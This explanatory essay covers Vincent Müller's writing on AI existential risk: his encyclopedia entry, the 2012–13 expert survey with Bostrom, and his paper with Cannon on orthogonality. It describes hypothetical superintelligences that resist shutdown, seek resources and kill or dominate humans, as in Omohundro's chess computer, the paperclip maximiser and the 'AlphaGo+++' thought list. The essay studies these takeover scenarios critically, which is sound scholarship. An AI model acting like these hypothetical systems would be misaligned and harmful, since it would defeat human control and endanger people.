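# Vincent C. Müller on AI expert surveys, orthogonality and existential risk

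## Vincent Müller and his encyclopedia account of AI risk

Vincent C. Müller is a philosopher who works on the theory and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a chair at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in Germany and directs its Centre for Philosophy and AI Research. He has made three contributions to the debate on whether AI could cause human extinction. In 2012–13, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would match people in most professions by some time between 2040 and 2050. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), he and Michael Cannon, then his doctoral student, argued that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is not sound. He also wrote the entry on AI ethics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an online reference work by academic philosophers, which is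 a convenient place to learn the standard argument.

Müller studied at Marburg, Hamburg, London and Oxford. According to his website, he was a professor at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki from 1998 to 2019 and also held research fellowships at Oxford (2011–15) and Leeds (from 2016). He then took a chair at Eindhoven, and in 2022 he moved to FAU with a Humboldt Professorship worth 3.5 million euros. FAU calls the professorship Germany's most prestigious research prize in *What AI is, what it can be and what it should be* (2024).

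He also runs the conference series "Philosophy and Theory of AI" (PT-AI), co-edits the journal *Philosophy of AI* and is preparing the Oxford handbook on the subject. Before he became a critic of the argument for existential risk from AI, he edited the journal issues that published two papers on which later writers about that risk rely heavily. Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) contains the orthogonality thesis, and a 2014 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro discusses a chess computer that resists attempts to switch it off.

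### The two steps

Müller's encyclopedia entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, covers topics from privacy to employment, with one section on existential risk. In the 2026 revision, he presents the case that AI poses this risk as a "classic narrative" with two steps.

In the first step, AI keeps improving until it passes the human level and becomes superintelligent. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller describes a sharp break at this point, the singularity, after which people no longer control the development of AI and can hardly predict it. In the second step, there is a significant probability of massive harm. The worst harm would be human extinction, and Müller calls the risk of this "existential risk". "Catastrophic risk" is the wider category, which covers very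 large and lasting damage.

To explain why there should be a break and not just steady improvement, Müller quotes an argument that the mathematician Irvin Good made in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

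The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his argument for the singularity on hardware. Computing power had doubled about every two years since 1970, and in 1999 he extrapolated from this trend to predict supercomputers with human computing capacity by 2010, the uploading of minds by 2030 and the singularity by 2045. Müller objects that processing power is not the same as intelligence, but he agrees with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth. He gives the example of thirty steps, the first one metre long and each twice as long as the one before. Together they cover 2³⁰ − 1 metres, a little over a million kilometres, which is almost three times the distance to the Moon. The version of the argument now in common use, which Müller credits to the philosopher David Chalmers, concerns growth in intelligence itself and does not depend on Kurzweil's extrapolation.

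The first step does not imply a bad outcome. Kurzweil expects a good one, and Müller groups Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with him. The argument that superintelligence would cause harm also needs a claim about what such a system would want. Müller writes that superintelligent systems may well have preferences that conflict with the existence of humans, and would have the power to act on them. They might also end humanity because they did not care about it.

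According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals vary independently, so in principle an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Müller contrasts the thesis with a Kantian tradition in ethics, in which a more rational agent better understands what is moral and is better able to do it. If the Kantians are right, a superintelligence would tend towards benevolence and the second step fails.

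Orthogonality only establishes what is possible, and a superintelligence with harmless goals is as possible as one with terrible goals. Instrumental convergence is meant to show that harm is likely. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom's example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips, and Omohundro's is a program that plays chess as well as it can. Neither goal involves hurting people, but either machine would do better with more resources, and people are using those resources for something else.

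Anyone who accepts both steps faces the control problem, the question of how humans could control a superintelligent system. Müller thinks direct control of a system already in use looks very difficult, even if the system is an "oracle" that only answers questions. Most of the discussion is therefore about the design stage. The hope is to give the system values that match human values, so that nobody has to control it afterwards if those values stay stable. This raises hard technical problems as well as old philosophical questions about what values are and whose values to choose.

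### From the 2020 version to the 2026 revision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published the first version on 30 April 2020. The revision followed in late March 2026, and Glawson (2026) listed it among that week's revised entries in *Online Philosophy Resources Weekly Update* on 30 March.

In the 2020 version the topic came last of ten main debates, titled "Singularity". Müller ended that section with critics who want an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI and see less need for the "big ethics" of existential risk. In the revision the topic is eighth of ten, titled "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", ahead of a section on society, politics and economics and another on policy. It would be a mistake to read much into the move, because employment, which had its own section in 2020, is now part of the section on society, and Müller thinks his original ordering has held up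 reasonably well.

The arguments changed more than the order did. In 2020 Müller gave a lot of room to doubts about the singularity. He wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional, so that one could rank all intelligent agents on a single line (mathematically, a total order), yet neither discusses intelligence at length in his books. This objection is serious because, if a crow, a lawyer and a chess program are good at different things, there may be no fact about which of them is the most intelligent, and then it is unclear what "passing the human level" means. Müller also pointed out that the singularity might never happen, because it is impossible conceptually or in practice, or because people prevent it. Many practitioners assume that current AI is not heading there. Müller allowed that they may have good reasons, but thought they might also fear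 bad publicity or overestimate the practical obstacles.

Müller left the point about ranking out of the 2026 section, which is a loss, since it does not depend on how fast AI is moving. He instead covers a newer dispute, citing his own paper with Cannon, in which they find two different notions of intelligence in the argument for existential risk, and against it a 2024 defence of orthogonality by Leonard Dung, a former postdoctoral researcher at Müller's centre. He also reports a reply by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to sceptics who complain that extinction scenarios are speculative. They argue that anyone who dismisses the danger is relying on a "survival story" that is just as speculative.

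Instrumental convergence is another addition. The 2020 section also used the paperclip machine and the chess program, but as examples of the King Midas problem, in which someone makes a mistaken request and gets consequences they would never have wanted. Instrumental convergence concerns the means a machine would choose under nearly any request. Without it, the 2020 account gave little reason to think that a hostile superintelligence was probable as well as possible.

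In 2020, Müller cited an estimate by Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power available to train a single AI system doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is a 300,000-fold increase, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold one. By 2026, he could add that AI systems had passed many benchmarks, that experts had changed their estimates of when machines would reach human professional ability, and that most predictions of the previous five years had turned out too low. He expects a change as fundamental as the industrial revolution if progress continues as it was going in early 2026. As a counterexample, he cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Nearly a decade later, that prediction had not come true.

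Müller holds that the date of a singularity does not really matter for long-term thinking. In 2020 he illustrated this with 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In 2026 he changed the numbers to 3, 30 and 3,000, a small edit that reflects the change of mood.

In the revision, Müller still treats it as an open question whether AI is on course towards general intelligence at roughly the human level. Fast progress is evidence only for the first step, and has no bearing on whether a very capable system would have goals that are bad for people.

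### Risk as one part of AI ethics

In the introduction to the revision, Müller separates AI ethics from the study of AI risk, by which he means work on which consequences are probable and how to avoid the bad ones. He gives five reasons why AI ethics should not be entirely about risk:

- Some ethical considerations do not concern consequences. Reading a stranger's private messages may wrong that person even if nothing comes of it.
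- Where consequences do matter, people still have to decide how to evaluate them, and that is an ethical discussion of its own.
- Technical discussions about avoiding risks are not part of ethics.
- Some of the bad consequences are already here, so "risk" is the wrong word for them.
- AI ethics should not be only negative. It should also produce a positive vision of a future worth wanting.

The reason about technical work concerns only the division of labour between disciplines, and Müller calls technical AI safety a highly important task for society. The reason about present harm does not rebut the argument about extinction. Together, the five reasons support the claim as he words it, with "entirely" in it, but someone who thinks extinction is the most important problem in AI ethics could accept them all. Müller separately suggests that people's sense of what is important depends on where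 they come from, and writes that superintelligence perhaps seems more central to people in affluent and peaceful societies.

Müller's wish for a positive vision predates the revision. When he came to Erlangen, FAU described his task, in *The philosophy of artificial intelligence* (2022), as helping to develop a guiding vision for "humane AI", meaning intelligence that serves human purposes. He returned to the theme on 24 April 2026 in an interview of more than two hours on the podcast The Trajectory, whose host, Daniel Faggella, runs a series on what kinds of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future. According to Faggella's *AI Is Accelerating*, Müller asked where AI development is going and what goals it should serve, and he saw limits in how current systems deal with the physical world and coordinate their different capabilities. The first limit fits his remark in the encyclopedia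 that a football-playing robot is proving slower to build than a chess-playing computer was. Such limits suggest that the first step will come later, but they give little reason to think it will never happen.

### How much attention the long term deserves

In both versions of the entry, Müller argues that philosophers have good reason to discuss existential risk from AI even if they consider it very improbable. In 2020 he cited the very high impact of a singularity and the chance that the sceptics are mistaken. In 2026 he gives only the second reason, writing that those who reject the arguments "should acknowledge that they might be wrong." This is a low bar, because discussion requires little sacrifice. Giving up work on privacy or holding back a useful technology would require more, and Müller adds in the revision that being too cautious has drawbacks, as does being too bold.

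*Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics* (2025) addresses how to divide effort between present and distant problems. Some authors want AI ethics to focus heavily on problems that are clearly visible today, others on problems that may come later and would be far more serious. Müller calls this a false dilemma because any rational agent considers both short-term and long-term consequences, much as a person can pay the rent and save for old age. People would have to favour a single time horizon only in a very unusual situation, which he calls an "ethical singularity". He finds just one serious argument that they are in such a situation. Its premises are that the longer term involves an ethically "significantly different" situation and that this difference demands a version of "ethical fanaticism".

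In the encyclopedia, Müller explains fanaticism as the view that a very large long-run benefit, even at a low probability, overrules a medium-sized benefit that one can securely foresee. Suppose that one policy is certain to save a million people, and another has a one in a billion chance of saving ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future people. Multiplying the number of people by the probability gives ten million for the second policy, ten times the figure for the first. A fanatic would choose the second policy, and would do so at far worse odds if the imagined future population were large enough.

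Müller concludes that both premises have little in their favour and that AI ethics should return to the "normal balance" of expected utility, working on problems in all time horizons at once. The conclusion is sensible, but expected utility is an awkward basis for it. The expected utility of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and this calculation favoured the gamble in the example. If the value of an outcome has no upper limit, the normal balance is itself fanatical. Müller can avoid this by denying that long-term stakes are so different in size. Others would cap utility or ignore very small probabilities, but philosophers still disagree about whether either is acceptable.

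Another, simpler worry is that fanaticism is only an issue when the probability is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten does not need an unusual theory of value to rank it above most present problems.

The chapter appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of paired essays edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. It is paired with an essay by Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The editors report that Häggström is much more worried about existential risk than Müller is, but that the two broadly agree that attention to near-term risks need not rule out attention to long-term ones. How worried to be depends largely on how probable the bad outcomes are, and more than a decade earlier Müller and Bostrom had asked AI experts to estimate such probabilities.

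## The 2012–13 survey of AI experts

In 2012 some people expected superintelligence within a few decades and thought it very dangerous, while others considered the subject science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what experts thought, so from November 2012 they invited about 550 people to fill in a short online questionnaire and received 170 responses. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the full results; a short version appeared in 2014. The text posted on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025 is the 2016 chapter, not a new survey.

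An earlier poll, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered his question on a machine "takeover" thought the risk negligible. At the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

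### The groups and the questions

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups:

- **PT-AI:** participants in Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. 43 of 88 responded.
- **AGI:** participants in two Oxford conferences on "artificial general intelligence" in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. 72 of 111 responded.
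- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. 26 of about 250 responded.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States. 29 responded.

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. They wanted a term that would not put off any of the people surveyed. "Human-level intelligence" is vague and meets resistance, and "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" are associated with particular camps. The definition concerns only what the machine can do, so respondents did not have to decide whether it would really think.

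The definition was still ambiguous, so two people who gave the same year may have been predicting quite different things. "Most professions" could mean most of the entries on a list, or the professions in which most people work, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify. Respondents raised other problems in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent asked whether a separate program for each profession would count, in which case machines had perhaps already reached the target, depending on how finely one divides professions. Another, Mark Bishop, pointed out that someone could expect machines to match people in several separate professions by some year and still deny that they would ever do so in most professions at once.

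Respondents first selected the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make them think about what it involves before naming a date. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. They could choose any year up to 5000, or "never".

Respondents answered the other two questions on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. In one, they estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after HLMI exists. Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence, although Bostrom's own definition is stricter and not limited to professions. In the last question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

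### The dates

The table gives the median answers, the median being the value with half of the answers below it and half above.

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
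| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The best-known result is the 50% date, which Müller and Bostrom give as 2040–50, a range Müller used again in his paper with Cannon. The range covers the four group medians but doesn't reflect the respondents' uncertainty, which was large. A typical respondent put 53 years between the 10% date and the 90% date. The overall median of 2040 is also the median of the AGI group, by far the largest, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2040 for the TOP100 group as well, but that row repeats the combined figures.

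The AGI group affected the estimates for the step to superintelligence even more. Its members thought superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI almost certain, whereas the most-cited authors gave it even odds. All four groups thought a jump within two years unlikely, so few respondents can have expected an intelligence explosion as abrupt as the one Good described.

The averages leave out everyone who answered "never". This makes little difference to the 50% date, for which only 7 people gave that answer, but 28 did so for the 90% date. The 90% median of 2075 is therefore the middle of 142 answers, and about 71 of the 170 respondents (42%) gave that year or an earlier one. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through the dated ones, so it should be later than 2075.

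The "never" answers also fit badly with the question on approaches, where 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At least 20 of them must have given a year for the 50% date or skipped that question. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one answer.

### "One in three"

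In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The figure comes from the average probabilities in this table:

| Group (%) | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
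| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Adding the last two columns gives 35% for PT-AI, 36% for AGI, 19% for EETN and 21% for TOP100. The overall figure of 31% weights each group by its number of responses:

(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) / 170 ≈ 31

PT-AI and AGI supplied 115 of the 170 responses, so they largely determine the overall figure. Weighting the four groups equally changes it only slightly, to (35 + 36 + 19 + 21) / 4, or about 28%. However the groups are weighted, the two conference groups gave figures above one in three, while the other two gave about one in five. For "extremely bad" alone, the conference groups' figures are two to four times as high as the others'.

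Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Members of both PT-AI and AGI had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The PT-AI result is still interesting, because a group with many sceptics about AI progress was almost as worried about the outcome as the enthusiasts.

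The abstract also gives the one-in-three figure right after mentioning superintelligence, which makes it look like the chance that superintelligence turns out badly. Respondents had to assume only that HLMI would exist, and many of them doubted that superintelligence would soon follow. Tom Ziemke, who commented on the questionnaire, objected that even this assumption forced people who did not believe in HLMI to give answers that would be hard to interpret.

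Journalists made the cruder mistake of treating the average probability of 18% as a share of experts, as in Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). An average of 18% could come from 170 people who all said 18%, or from 31 who were certain of catastrophe and 139 who ruled it out. Luke Muehlhauser was more careful in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), where he reported only the TOP100 group's figures of 40% for "on balance good" and 8% for existential catastrophe. He had reason to quote the most alarming number, since he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

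### Who answered and who did not

People who think HLMI is impossible or confused have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 PT-AI conference, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. The invitation had included an appeal to skeptics like him to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But recipients also learned from it that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and could infer a good deal from this about the interests of the people asking.

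To check whether non-response had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them for answers by personal email. Three replied. The one from PT-AI expected HLMI later than the group's median but earlier than its mean, and the two from TOP100 expected it earlier than both. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but said the sample was too small for confident judgement. The evidence is weaker than they acknowledged, because the 25 people who ignored a personal request are the ones most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

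Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them a single questionnaire and counted the response once for each group, so the 170 responses come from fewer than 170 people. They do not say how many people responded. They promised to put the raw data online, which would have let readers correct for the repeated counting and try other weightings, but by November 2026 the results page on the PT-AI website contained only a reference to the chapter.

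Recruiting at conferences is probably the most serious weakness. A more recent survey shows how much this kind of recruitment can skew results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% to a nearly identical question in 2023. Some of the gap may come from the years between the two surveys and from changes to the question, but much of it must come from who chooses to attend. Because of this problem, Müller and Bostrom were right to report their groups separately, and the TOP100 row is more informative than the total, even with only 29 people in it.

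In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran a rival poll among fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and presented it as evidence that few experts saw a threat. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows responded: 7.5% expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell, who was worried about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They added that more than half of the TOP100 respondents had given bad outcomes a probability of at least 15%.

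Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant date does not guarantee safety. Etzioni's dates hardly conflict with a median of 2040 or 2050 for HLMI. However, the 25% of his respondents who answered "never" suggest that Müller and Bostrom had reached too few sceptics. Bostrom thought their own respondents had put too little probability on late dates.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they meant to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They knew that predictions about AI tend to land about 25 years ahead no matter when they are made, and their own 50% median was 27 or 28 years ahead. They still concluded that superintelligence was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad, and that this was reason enough to study it. Recommending research requires much less evidence than defending the numbers as forecasts would, and a 21% probability of a bad outcome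 supports the recommendation about as well as 31%.

### The answers in hindsight

Respondents could tick as many research approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience with 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks had 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Recent progress in AI has come from combining these last three. The experts did not overlook them, but their answers don't show that they foresaw how far the combination would go. Robotics got only 4.1%, which is odd given how many professions require physical work. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave, so a poor guess about methods does not show that the dates were poor too.

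The median date respondents gave for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, and it did not arrive by then. This is almost no evidence against their forecasts, which implied a 90% chance of that outcome. The median date for a 50% chance is still more than a decade away, so the best check available is to compare the forecasts with what experts have said since.

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016. Scott Alexander welcomed the first on his blog Slate Star Codex because, unlike the earlier survey, it did not oversample experts at futurist conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that her team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, paid respondents and did not mention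 risk in the invitation. Only 15% took part, but enthusiasts cannot account for the median 5% probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, because people who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, whom the institute questioned in April and May 2026. The 50% dates look similar until one sees what each group was predicting:

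| Year of survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |

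Grace and colleagues also use the name HLMI, but for the version about every task, so comparing "HLMI dates" across the surveys means comparing a modest standard with an extreme one. Experts in 2023 gave a date only seven years later for a much harder achievement, which suggests that they expected faster progress than the experts of 2012–13 did. The 2026 date assumes that the milestone comes before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the 50% date to the late 2050s, for the same reason that counting the "never" answers moves Müller and Bostrom's 90% date.

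The two rows for 2023 give the strongest reason to doubt all such dates. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet asking about occupations moved the answer by about 70 years. Grace and colleagues found another large effect when they compared two ways of asking about HLMI. People asked for the year at a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for the probability at a given year put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the year, which produces earlier dates. If asking for the probability would also have doubled the wait in 2012–13, their date would have been in the late 2060s instead of 2040.

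Recent forecasts have nevertheless moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, in answers to the same question, the date by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The 2026 panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. During the survey period, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

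Views on the outcome have changed less. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which used nearly the same five options, reports average probabilities of 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad". The total of 27% is close to Müller and Bostrom's 31%, but the 9% for the worst outcome is half of their 18% and almost the same as the TOP100 group's 8%. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, lower than the average because a minority gave very high estimates.

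Unlike Müller and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues also asked about a reason for worry. They summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for, which may not be what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

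## The charge that the risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Bostrom had asked experts how likely a bad outcome was, but not why anyone should expect one. Müller turned to the reasons in his paper with Cannon, which appeared online in 2021 and in the journal *Ratio* in 2022. Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument for existential risk from AI to two premises and a conclusion:

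- **Premise 1 (singularity claim):** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- **Premise 2 (orthogonality thesis):** Intelligence of any level is compatible with any goals.
- **Conclusion:** Superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises, each under its own reading. Their complaint is that no single reading of "intelligence" makes both of them true.

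### How the meaning shifts

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An argument becomes invalid if a word changes its meaning partway through. Take the argument that light furniture is easy to carry, this oak wardrobe is light, and therefore the wardrobe is easy to carry. Both premises can be true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. Using one meaning throughout makes the argument valid but one premise false. If "light" means "not heavy", the second premise is false because the wardrobe is heavy. The first is false if the word means "pale", since pale furniture is not generally easy to carry.

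Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning in the same way. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on and revise goals. They base this on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which compares the machine with people in virtually all domains. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to given goals. When Bostrom introduced the thesis, he took intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already condensed over 70 definitions into a similar one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

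With "g" for general and "i" for instrumental, the argument becomes:

- **Premise 1:** Superintelligent (g) AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- **Premise 2:** Intelligence (i) of any level is compatible with any goals.
- **Conclusion:** Superintelligent (g, i) AI is an existential risk to humanity.

One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence should also be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part. Their answer is logically correct. For example, a person of any height can have almost any weight, but it does not follow that a healthy person of any height can, because health restricts weight. The ability to reflect on goals might similarly restrict which goals a system ends up with.

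They summarise the problem in a small table, question marks included:

| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

To rescue the argument, someone has to show that one of the two doubtful combinations is fine after all.

### General intelligence in both premises

If both premises are about general intelligence, the singularity claim holds but orthogonality becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, often because two goals conflict, and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance could not do the same.

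Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this argument. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect without ever revising anything, or might revise their goals but fail to act on the new ones. They reply to all four that people sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, so orthogonality would need substantial new arguments. Whether a machine's reflection would lead to good results is a separate question, and the answer depends on disputed claims about moral truth and moral motivation.

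One can also object that instrumental intelligence may be enough for both premises, if the singularity claim requires only performance. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open how the system works inside. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but it does not require the machine to reconsider its goals. A system could write a better essay on ethics than any philosopher because doing so serves some other goal.

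### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible, though they suspect that it would need to understand agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections. In one sense, such a superintelligence already exists, since the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero play far better than any human, yet nobody thinks that they threaten humanity. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for such a program to become a threat. They call the set of things that an agent treats as relevant to its problem its "frame", after the frame problem in AI, which is the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a given situation. A chess program's frame is a board of 64 squares. It has no information about anything else, including the machine it runs on, so as long as it stays within that frame, it is harmless however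 well it plays.

In the stories about dangerous AI, the system leaves its frame. Omohundro's chess computer aims to maximise its chess performance. After much self-improvement, it works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and a guarantee of its own survival. It might study its opponents' psychology, and might conclude that the safest course is to divert all energy to itself or kill everyone. Russell argues that a robot that has to fetch coffee needs no built-in drive for self-preservation, because it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

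Müller and Cannon object that both machines are now doing something that looks like general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the afternoon and let the child win, or can stop playing because something more important has come up. They consider moving between narrower and wider frames an important feature of general intelligence, and Omohundro's computer becomes dangerous only because it can do this.

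They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, and his problem, to fight and stay alive, remains much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Calling both "just problem solving" would miss the difference between optimising within one frame and moving between frames.

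So the instrumental reading leads back to the general one. If the system can realise that electricity is relevant to chess, Müller and Cannon ask why its realisations should stop before it sees the relevance of reflecting on its goals. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they write. To show how arbitrary, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence, and sort fourteen thoughts by whether the standard picture allows the system to have them:

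- **Accessible (4):** It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. It cannot win if someone turns it off. Dominating the world would improve its chances, and so would killing all humans.
- **Not accessible (10):** Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. It is responsible for its actions. World domination may bring suffering and violate rights. Killing everyone has negative utility, keeping promises is better than breaking them, and stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, in each case other things being equal. Some things matter more than winning at Go. Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, some goals are better than others, and the most overall utility is better than the least.

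The lists are effective because it does seem odd that a machine clever enough to plan a bank robbery should be unable to consider whether anything matters more than Go. But the second list mixes facts with evaluations. It is a fact that stabbing people hurts them, and a system that has to predict what people will do needs many such facts. The conclusion that one should therefore avoid stabbing them is an evaluation. AlphaGo+++ can use any fact that changes its chance of winning, whether about Go stones, power cables or police officers, but it has no such use for the judgment that winning is unimportant. There is therefore a non-arbitrary line between asking what leads to the goal and asking whether the goal is worth having. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise separates being able to consider a thought from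 accepting it as true.

The general is a poor example for the same reason. She gives up a battle to win the war, which changes her means but not her final goal. A general who asked whether her country should be fighting at all would be reflecting on goals in the sense that the argument requires. As Müller and Cannon describe her, she has very wide-ranging instrumental intelligence, which is just what they doubt can exist without reflection on final goals. *Instrumental goals equally tractable*, a short article on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, makes the underlying point that any competent agent constantly has to work out how to do one thing on the way to another without spoiling a third.

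### Must the AI escape, and must every goal be possible?

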